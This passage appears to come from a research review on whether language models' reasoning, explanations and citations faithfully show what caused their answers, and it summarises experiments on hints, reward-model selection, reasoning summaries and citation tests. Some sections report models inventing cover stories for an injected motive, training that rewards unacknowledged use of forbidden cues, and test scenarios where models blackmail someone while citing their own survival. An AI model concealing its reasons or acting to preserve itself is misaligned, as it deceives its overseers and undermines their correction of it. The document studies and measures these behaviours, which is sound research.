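One algebra problem shows how an error in the reasoning can change the answer. The problem states that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

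The model tended to rely most on its reasoning on tasks where reasoning improved its accuracy most. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems but left it at 96% on the easiest science questions. One exception was a logic dataset, where answers depended strongly on reasoning that barely improved accuracy. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. More recent models also continue reasoning after their answer is settled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative".

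The paraphrase result is the most relevant to rewriting. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it couldn't steer the reasoning towards a particular answer, and its rewording did little harm to accuracy. But accuracy is an average, so some individual answers may still have changed.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested on a larger scale whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on academic questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

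The researchers had used altered numbers for the word problems and false statements for the other sets, so they also swapped the two kinds of error. False statements misled the model on 6.5% of word problems, while altered numbers misled it on 64.5% of multistep arithmetic problems from the hard set. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

The low figure for word problems seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo almost always followed wrong numbers on such problems. But the two studies used different models, and Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after they corrupted one step, which gave it a chance to recover. Whether the model may continue after the edit can affect how much dependence a test reveals.

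A model that recovers from an error in its written reasoning may point out the error or silently write the correct value. Readers learn why the answer departs from the earlier text only in the first case, but researchers struggle to tell the two apart. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions for their judge model, and the share of recoveries classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

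### RFEval and the effect of reinforcement learning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) counts silent recovery as unfaithful. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each with a faulty argument written by OpenAI's o3. The model under test first answers normally, giving output *o*. It then answers with the faulty argument at the start of its reasoning, as though it had written the argument, giving *o′*. A judge model identifies the position that each part of the output takes, and a case counts only if the faulty argument opposes the model's original position.

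The score has two ingredients. Consistency, written *χ*, is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all take the same position, or if the text openly justifies each change of position. Influence, written *κ*, is 1 if the faulty argument changes the position of either the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer. The model is faithful on a problem only if:

$$\chi(o)=1,\quad \chi(o')=1\quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(o,o')=1$$

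Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small scored lowest, at 26.1%, just below gpt-oss-120b at 27.5%. Scores were lowest on code and mathematics, where a model had to repair an error to reach a working solution and often did so without mentioning it.

Han and colleagues compared versions of the same models to isolate the effect of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score from 60.05% to 46.32% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61.38% to 50.93% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer but not on whether the reasoning leads to that answer.

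Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. A version of MiMo trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 58.74%, compared with 59.33% for the base model, although fewer of its cases qualified for scoring.

Training that makes a model better at resisting bad arguments could also lower its faithfulness score because of how the score is defined. If a model spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer, its position hasn't changed, so *κ* is zero and the case counts as unfaithful, even though the text explains what happened. Jia and Mu did find that errors spread less in a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. But this effect can't account for most failures in RFEval, because the most common problem was inconsistency after the injection.

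### Asking models about an injected reason

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into a model's reasoning and then asked the model to explain the result. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. The inserted text was an instruction to leave that item out, with a reason. For Einstein, an extreme reason was that he was human and the writer hated humans, while a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

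The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the injected reason and presented it as its own.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in list, no injection | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item in list, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item in list, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
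| Disclosed extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Extreme reasons made the item appear 73 to 92 percentage points less often, and plausible ones 56 to 93 points less often. The models rarely disclosed the extreme reason and usually invented a respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recalled the injected motive and planned a cover story, which the visible answer then gave, so only a reader with access to the reasoning would have learned the cause.

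Two details of the design may exaggerate the concealment. The sample conversations begin with a system prompt that describes the reasoning section as private and visible to users only with the model's permission. If the main runs used the same prompt, it may have encouraged the models to withhold the reason. There were also as many follow-up questions as injected runs (30,000), so the researchers apparently asked even when the item had stayed in the list. That would lower DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates in particular.

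The injected text also combined an order to leave out an item with a reason for doing so. Qwen3-235B dropped the item about equally often whichever reason was given, which suggests that it was mainly following the order. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that text in the reasoning section can control the answer, but not that the stated reason did so.

### How reasoning can cause an answer and misreport why

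A hint can change what a model writes, and the writing can then change the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, which leads the model to recall facts supporting B and skip its usual check of the answer. Those facts then lead it to choose B. The reasoning is causally faithful because it produced the answer, but it doesn't fully explain the choice because it never mentions the professor. It would pass a test that edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, but fail one that checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

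Zaman and Srivastava measured the two routes separately, using reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Let *x* be the question and *x<sub>h</sub>* the question with the hint. Let *c* and *c<sub>h</sub>* be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and *p<sub>h</sub>* the probability that it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)$$

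$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning it produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B and smaller on two for Gemma-3-4B. Metadata that gave the answer had a mostly direct effect, which is consistent with models writing reasoning to justify an answer they had already chosen.

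Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, followed the indirect route sentence by sentence. They found 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that reasoning, and had it continue 100 times.

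The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was copied. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence obviously responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint. This pattern has been called "nudged reasoning".

Deleting an admission such as "the professor suggests B" may therefore leave much of the hint's influence in place, even if the system generates the answer again. The hint also affected which facts the remaining text includes and omits.

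### Edits that the model would not write

An edited passage may be unlike anything the model would produce, and that difference may itself affect the model's response. Jia and Mu admit that no model spontaneously writes some of the sentences they inserted. A weak effect can therefore mean that the model ignored a sentence because it was unlike its own writing, rather than that its own reasoning had no influence.

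Macar and colleagues compared sentences inserted into a model's reasoning with sentences the model generated itself at the same point. In fictional scenarios where reasoning models could blackmail someone or expose private information, they added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or other reasons to hold back. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model's other runs, had little effect on the outcome. Continuations sampled from the model and selected for the intended meaning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely.

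Deletion has a related problem, because a model may express the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to the blackmail scenario, in which models often wrote that their own survival came first. Those statements were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how the models acted, so the stated motive did little to cause their behavior. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

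## Experiments that select or rewrite rationales

The experimenters above edited rationales sentence by sentence, which developers rarely do. Developers instead generate several rationales and keep the highest-scoring one, train the model to write more like the high-scoring ones, or show readers a summary in place of the original. Whether the result is faithful depends largely on what the score measures. In an early and influential experiment, the score measured whether people found the explanation acceptable.

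### Choosing explanations that people accept

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, explain answers from two datasets. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and SNLI contains sentence pairs for the inference task described earlier. For each item, GPT-3 wrote one explanation by always choosing the most probable next word and four more by random sampling. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

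All three workers accepted the most probable explanation for 46.3% of CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of SNLI items. They unanimously accepted at least one of the five explanations for 79.5% and 51.2% of items, respectively. The extra explanations were worse on average, as the workers unanimously accepted 25.1% and 11.3% of them, so the gain came entirely from having more to choose from.

The researchers trained a smaller language model on the workers' judgments to filter the five explanations for an acceptable one, and measured how often its choice had unanimous approval.

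| How the system chose one of the five | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that read only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter that also read the question and answer | 59.9% | 38.7% |

Even without seeing the question or the answer, the filter predicted which explanations people accepted far better than chance, so the wording alone explained much of their judgment. With the full filter, people preferred GPT-3's explanations to one set of human-written explanations for CommonsenseQA on 70.1% of items, up from 45.7% without it.

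These results don't show whether GPT-3's explanations match its own reasons for an answer, because the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked only for an explanation. They had found in pilot studies that they couldn't judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. When GPT-3 had to choose the answer itself, it was right on 50.8% of CommonsenseQA items and 46% of SNLI items. On the others, it had explained an answer it would not have given, so the explanation could not describe how it reached that answer. People rated those explanations about as highly as the rest. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real applications. Training a filter on such ratings does not teach it to favour explanations that match how the model reached its answer.

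### Selection by a reward model

Developers now usually automate such judgments with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between responses to score new ones. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how using a reward model to choose between responses affects written reasoning. They built two settings in which the prompt contains a useful cue but forbids the model to use it.

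In the Math Book setting, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The model is instructed not to use the solutions. In the BiasQA setting, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence that mentions a profession, such as toolmaker. It is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

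To measure how much the model used the cue, the researchers also ran the same items with the relevant solution replaced by one from an unrelated problem, or the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". If the answers are more accurate or more stereotyped with the cue present, the model is using it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the cue correspondingly more often, it omits some of that use.

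The model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A larger Llama model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 95% of a sample from Math Book but only 79% of one from BiasQA, where it tended to flag stereotyping that the text didn't express.

#### Why the reward model favours concealment

A separate test shows the incentive directly. The researchers had a model write three responses to each of 200 algebra problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solution, and a right answer that didn't mention it. A 27-billion-parameter reward model then scored all three.

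When the prompt forbade using the solutions, right answers with an admission of using them scored lower than right answers without one, but still higher than wrong answers. When the prompt didn't forbid this, right answers scored highly with or without the admission. The reward model therefore penalised violations of the instruction, but it could only penalise those that appeared in the text.

Suppose one response works out the answer, and another copies the answer and then adds a plausible derivation. If the two texts are identical, the reward model must give them the same score, which is an instance of the information limit described earlier. Selection favours responses that combine a right answer with no visible violation, so a model can end up producing misleading reasoning without any intent to cheat or deceive.

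#### Best of 16

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They compared this with single, unselected responses.

| | Math Book: correct | Math Book: acknowledged cue | BiasQA: stereotyped | BiasQA: acknowledged cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no cue | 56.4% | 0.1% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
| One response, with cue | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
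| Best of 16, no cue | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |
| Best of 16, with cue | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |

With the solution present as a cue, selection raised accuracy on Math Book from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign of greater potential for deception, but the averages are weaker evidence than they look. Selection raised accuracy even more without the solution, so the solution's contribution to accuracy shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The fall in acknowledgments amounts to two or three of the 254 test problems. Almost no responses acknowledged using the solution even before selection, so the reward model had few acknowledgments to reject.

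BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection increases use of a forbidden cue, in this case a profession. The profession made stereotyped answers 7.6 points more common before selection and 20.9 points more common after it. Its effect on acknowledgments grew less, from 13.5 to 22.2 points. This suggests that some of the additional use was unacknowledged, although averages can't show in which responses.

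The researchers therefore also counted individual misleading responses. They classed a response as misleading if it gave the correct or stereotyped answer without acknowledging the cue, and the model didn't give that answer when the cue was removed. The share of misleading responses rose steadily with the number of samples, in both settings and with both reward models.

#### Preference training

A reward model can also be used to train the model itself. Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

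After training with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the share of misleading responses on BiasQA rose from 13.7% to 20.8% when the model gave its most probable response, and from 14.1% to 25.0% when the researchers used the majority answer of 16 samples. On Math Book, the share for the most probable response rose less, from 24.8% to 27.2%. The effect on Math Book was larger for a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where the share based on majority answers rose from 21.1% to 39.9%.

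The effect depends on the reward model. Training with a different one, which had 8 billion parameters, slightly reduced misleading responses in BiasQA. Reward models differ in how strongly they favor stereotyped answers and how severely they penalize admissions, and these preferences determine what the trained model learns. More generally, training a model against any judge that reads its reasoning can teach it to write reasoning the judge accepts.

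Some of the responses counted as misleading probably reflect chance. Before preference training, the model's most probable response on 24.8% of Math Book problems was right only when the prompt included the solution, and did not acknowledge it. But including the solution raised overall accuracy by only 18.1 points, so the model must have answered at least 6.7% of problems correctly without the solution and incorrectly with it. Small changes to a prompt can evidently change whether an answer is right for reasons unrelated to copying, so the comparisons between training methods are more reliable than the absolute rates.

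### Telling the reward model what affected the answer

Ferreira and colleagues' proposed remedy gives the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. For each response, they run the model again on the prompt without the cue. If the answer changes in the relevant way, they append a disclaimer to the original response before scoring it, such as a sentence stating that the model used the solutions. The reward model can then penalise the violation as if the response itself had disclosed it.

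The experiment tested two rules for adding the disclaimer. The simpler rule adds it whenever the answers with and without the cue differ. The stricter rule adds it only when the answer is correct or stereotyped with the cue but not without it. The stricter rule flags fewer accidental changes but requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

In best-of-16 selection with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the stricter rule lowered accuracy on Math Book from 93.6% to 87.5%. Accuracy without the solution was 78.6%, so the rule removed 41% of the advantage the solution gave. In BiasQA, it lowered the share of stereotyped answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, removing 71% of the profession's effect. The simpler rule removed only 9% of the advantage on Math Book and 32% of the effect in BiasQA.

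A control experiment added the disclaimer to every response. This did little to reduce the cue's effect, because a uniform disclaimer gave the reward model no information about which responses depended on the cue. The benefit therefore came from the information gained by running the model again.

The same disclaimers also changed the results of preference training. The figures below are the percentages of misleading responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

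| Training | Math Book, most probable response | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, most probable response | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B, simpler rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 27B, stricter rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B, simpler rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
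| 8B, stricter rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

On BiasQA, both rules brought the rates below those of the untrained model. On Math Book, the remedy undid only part of the harm. The majority figures stayed above 31% under both rules, compared with 27.2% before training, and the simpler rule made the results slightly worse with the larger reward model.

It also worked mainly by discouraging use of the cue, rather than by encouraging the model to admit it. The researchers added the disclaimer whether or not the reasoning already acknowledged the cue, so a response that acknowledged it gained no advantage over a misleading one. In best-of-16 selection under the stricter rule, acknowledgments went from 1.7% to 1.8% on Math Book and from 30.3% to 29.0% on BiasQA. After preference training with the larger reward model, acknowledgments became more common on BiasQA but not on Math Book.

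That result is sensible when the cue is forbidden. If the model may use the cue and readers only need to know about it, a scorer should compare the disclaimer with the reasoning and reward agreement. The same reruns would provide the evidence for this. A system could also show the disclaimer to readers, or discard the responses that trigger it, as Ferreira and colleagues suggest for monitoring.

The method can detect only influences that someone thought to remove. In these settings, the researchers knew where the cue was and what a harmless replacement would look like. They acknowledge that finding good replacements is much harder when the influence is subtle, and propose having one language model find possible influences and another rewrite the prompt without them. In a preliminary test on 300 programming questions in the same format as Math Book, the stricter rule reduced the cue's effect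 in three of four comparisons, but acknowledgment rates stayed about the same.

### Training explanations to support the answer

Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use a signal that doesn't require anyone to name a possible cause. They observe that a model may give the same reason for opposite answers, in which case the reason can't explain why the model chose one over the other. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to explain why a hotel review was genuine, and separately why it was fake, it pointed to positive language both times.

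They measure how far an explanation supports the chosen answer by having the model judge the review again with the explanation in its input. For a question *q*, an answer *a*, its opposite *¬a* and an explanation *e*, the consistency score is:

$$C(e)=\log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)}$$

Here *M* is the probability the model assigns. The score is positive if the explanation raises the probability of the model's answer, and negative if it lowers it.

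The experiments used three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, first trained to detect fake hotel and product reviews. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations had negative scores, depending on the model. The researchers then sampled 80 explanations for each training review, paired some of the most consistent with some of the least consistent, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. Average scores rose for every model on both datasets. For Llama-2 on hotel reviews, the average rose from −3.9 to 2.7. The average remained negative in three of the six model-dataset combinations.

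A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is false. The models had been trained to judge reviews without explanations and reached F1 scores of about 94%. F1 combines the share of fake reviews a classifier finds with the share of reviews it labels fake that really are. If a model is already nearly certain, adding any text may reduce its confidence. A true explanation that just repeats a phrase from the review also adds no evidence, because the model has already read that phrase.

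Zhao and Daumé tested whether more consistent explanations were also more faithful by training a student model on 10 or 20 examples of the original model's answers and explanations. The student then predicted the original model's answers to new reviews without seeing explanations. The idea is that an explanation of how a model decides should help someone predict its later decisions if it is faithful.

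Training for consistency raised the student's F1 score by 1.5 to 9.7 points compared with using the earlier explanations. The largest gain, from 75.5 to 85.2, was for the Yi-1.5 model on product reviews. Students trained on that model's answers alone scored 67.8.

This is indirect evidence of faithfulness at best. The original models were usually right, so an explanation that teaches the student to recognise fake reviews will also help it predict the models' answers, even if the models used different clues from the ones in their explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by usefulness, described in the first section, applies to student models as much as to people.

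The consistency score contains information that a text-only judge lacks, because it comes from the model's own probabilities. But it measures how the explanation affects a new judgment, and the model may have based its original answer on something else. Suppose a model calls a review fake because of its punctuation, but explains that the review lacks detail. If the model also treats a lack of detail as a sign of a fake, the false explanation will score well. Consistency training can therefore remove explanations that fail to distinguish between the answers, but it can't identify which of several persuasive reasons the model used.

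### Steering an explanation towards what influenced the answer

The method in *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) uses the model's internal activity while the model writes its explanation. It first calculates how much each word or word fragment in the question contributed to the answer, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the output and traces its score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step.

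They then ask the model to explain its answer and increase its attention to the parts of the question that contributed most. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes the next part. If *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attention weight on part *i* of the question and *R<sub>i</sub>* is its relevance to the answer, the new weight is:

$$A'_i = A_i + \alpha R_i$$

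The number *α* sets the strength of the intervention. The researchers chose the highest value that didn't make the text repetitive, and applied the intervention to three middle layers of the network. The method requires no training, and it leaves the answer unchanged because the model has already given it.

The main test used MMLU questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The researchers collected 1,000 such questions for each of four kinds of hint and asked the model to explain its choices. A judge model decided whether each explanation relied on the hint. In a second condition, the prompt explicitly asked the model to name any hint external to the question. The table gives the percentage of explanations that relied on the hint, before and after the intervention.

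| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B, general question | Llama 3.1 8B, question about hints | Qwen 2.5 7B, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 8.6 → 15.9 | 48.3 → 62.3 | 14.1 → 29.6 |
| Answer in metadata | 3.0 → 10.0 | 7.2 → 13.4 | 11.6 → 22.3 |
| Opinion of a professor | 36.1 → 47.7 | 59.4 → 65.6 | 66.3 → 69.1 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 → 10.7 | 24.5 → 25.8 | 14.4 → 17.3 |

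The intervention helped in every case shown, but for most hints, most explanations still didn't report the cause. Asking Llama directly about hints often helped more. But unlike the relevance scores, which are specific to the answer the model gave, the direct question is the same whatever the answer was based on. It also suggests that there was a hint to find, so a model might cite a hint that had no effect.

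These tests don't measure how often the intervention causes such false reports, since they include only questions where the hint changed the answer. A fair test would also include questions where the model saw the hint and didn't follow it. This matters because Siegel and colleagues found that longer explanations mention more irrelevant words as well as more relevant ones.

There is some evidence that the relevance scores themselves contribute to the improvement, since explanations improved less when the researchers replaced the scores with simpler measures based on attention. Adjusting *α* separately for each answer gave larger gains on a smaller sample, raising the rate for answers in grading code from 10.7% to 34.0%. But this adjustment deliberately pushes the text close to the point where the researchers considered it repetitive, and it takes about seven attempts on average.

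The method's relevance scores also cover only the text of the question, so if the answer came from memory, they cannot identify that memory as its basis. Steering might then direct the explanation towards the words in the question that contributed most, although those words explain little. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity. Alon and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash only without the intervention because they used both through a text interface.

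### Summaries that replace the reasoning

Users of the leading commercial models mostly see rewritten reasoning, if they see any. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the readable text that accompanies an answer is a summary of Claude's reasoning written by a different model. No display setting returns the original. Many models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default, and developers have to request the summary.

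OpenAI and Google offer similar summaries. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (June 2026 version) states that the company doesn't expose raw reasoning but can provide a summary on request, written by a "summarizer" whose level of detail can be adjusted. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. It says a summary may be empty if the settings exclude it, the model did too little reasoning, or the reasoning was in a form, such as images, that may have no text summary.

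Summarizing the reasoning rewrites it without generating the answer again. Anthropic states that the reasoning model never receives the summary. In later turns, the system restores the original reasoning from an encrypted copy, so the summary doesn't influence those answers either. The summary can correctly explain how the model reached its answer only if the original reasoning was faithful and the summary reports it accurately.

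In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers with one sentence naming Paris. The summary of the model's reasoning describes a plan to keep the answer brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. The reader can't tell whether the model considered this at length, mentioned it in passing or never wrote it, because the original reasoning isn't available.

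Anthropic says that summarization preserves the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no measurement of this. OpenAI doesn't describe what its summarizer leaves out or how accurate it is. The most useful missing figure is how often a summary keeps an admission from the original reasoning. A passing remark such as "the metadata gives B, so I'll go with that" may be the most important sentence in a long piece of reasoning, but a summarizer could easily omit it as a minor detail.

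Providers could measure this by running a cue test and counting acknowledgments in both texts. They would also need to check whether the summary makes the opposite error of presenting a tentative idea as the reason for the answer. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test measured only the model's accuracy, so it doesn't answer either question.

Outside researchers can't separate the two models' contributions. If they plant a hint in a prompt and the summary doesn't mention it, the reasoning model may have omitted it or the summarizer may have removed it. If the summary mentions the hint, they can't tell how prominent it was in the original reasoning. Rates measured on summaries therefore describe what users can learn from the whole system, and aren't directly comparable with rates measured on the raw reasoning of open models.

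## Tests of whether a citation follows the source of the answer

A citation names a document in the model's input, so an experimenter can change that document and run the model again. Researchers have planted words from the answer in another document, replaced the fact stated in the documents, and removed documents. Each change tests something different, and none alone shows which document the model used.

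### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues devised the planting test in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer and append it to a document that the model didn't cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
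4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same phrase.

In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added that name to the end of an unrelated passage about Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as the two original documents.

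The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages with each question.

| Where the phrase was planted | Cases | Phrase reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
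| Document retrieved for an arbitrary question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Document the model judged relevant but didn't cite | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Document the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published rates of 12%, 57% and 55% cover only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues discarded the other runs, about a third of the total, because they couldn't compare citations for a phrase that the model no longer wrote. The last column counts the discarded runs as ones in which the citation didn't follow the phrase.

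According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measures how often planting a phrase in a document leads the model to cite that document, and the 57% comes from documents that were already on topic. The model's citations in the first, unaltered run may have been accurate even where it later cited the altered document. A citation that doesn't change may still be post-rationalized, if the model answered from memory and the original document matched the answer better. The rates therefore put neither an upper nor a lower limit on unfaithful citation in ordinary use.

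Part of the gap between 12% and 57% may come from the order of documents in the prompt. The researchers altered relevant documents in place, but usually added the unrelated one at the end, as a sixth document. Command R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth. This may be partly because the documents were sorted by relevance, but being last could also have made the model less likely to cite the unrelated document.

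The test also assumes that the altered document doesn't support the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) checked this by giving the model only the altered document in cases where it had cited one. In the 273 cases with relevant but uncited documents, the model produced the original phrase 57 times, compared with 111 times when given only the documents it originally cited. The researchers conclude that most altered documents don't contain the claim. But the comparison is noisy, since even the originally cited documents led to the same phrase less than half the time, and the model could have produced it from memory in either condition.

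### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They instructed the model to use only the five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation, or else reply "I don't know". The one-citation rule makes the test stricter because Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation, whereas Command R+ could cite the altered document and keep its original citations.

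In their main example, the model was asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him that states he played the part. The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

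They always planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, they scored every case rather than requiring the planted words to reappear, because those words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted. They found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence and checked its citation.

Their main improvement is a control that keeps the same passages but leaves out the planted words. Subtracting the control rate from the planted rate gives the effect of the planted words themselves:

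$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{nothing planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer. For a passage brought in from another question, the researchers had to run the control. The models they tested cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 control cases overall.

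The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the original answer cited them, so the control rate is 100% if any citation to the passage counts. Planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, to between 79% and 90%. These raw rates are high because of how the researchers chose the passages. They are not evidence that planted words attract citations, which would suggest post-rationalization.

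| Dataset | Uncited passage | Passage from another question | Already cited, any citation: planted / control | Already cited, same sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% / 100% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% / 100% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% / 100% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% / 100% | 10.6% |

Except for the planted and control pairs, the table shows effects after subtracting the control. The last column counts only citations for the sentence whose words the researchers planted. The effect there is positive, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted phrase, so the control doesn't account for their 55%.

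Khan and Bhuyan summarize the main result as roughly one citation in seven on the datasets drawn from Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is about one in eleven. The rate was much lower for RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference is responsible, so a rate from one dataset shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

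On Natural Questions, Qwen's 14.0% is well below the 39% of all cases in which Command R+ cited a relevant but previously uncited document. The two tests used different models and chose the planted words differently. The Command R+ test also allowed several citations per statement, which probably made the model more willing to add a doubtful one.

### Training search agents on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that match a reference. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. Since all four models started from the same weights, differences between them should come from the later training.

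The agents normally write their own search queries, but here they received the same five passages as the base model. The table shows the effect of planting words in an uncited passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
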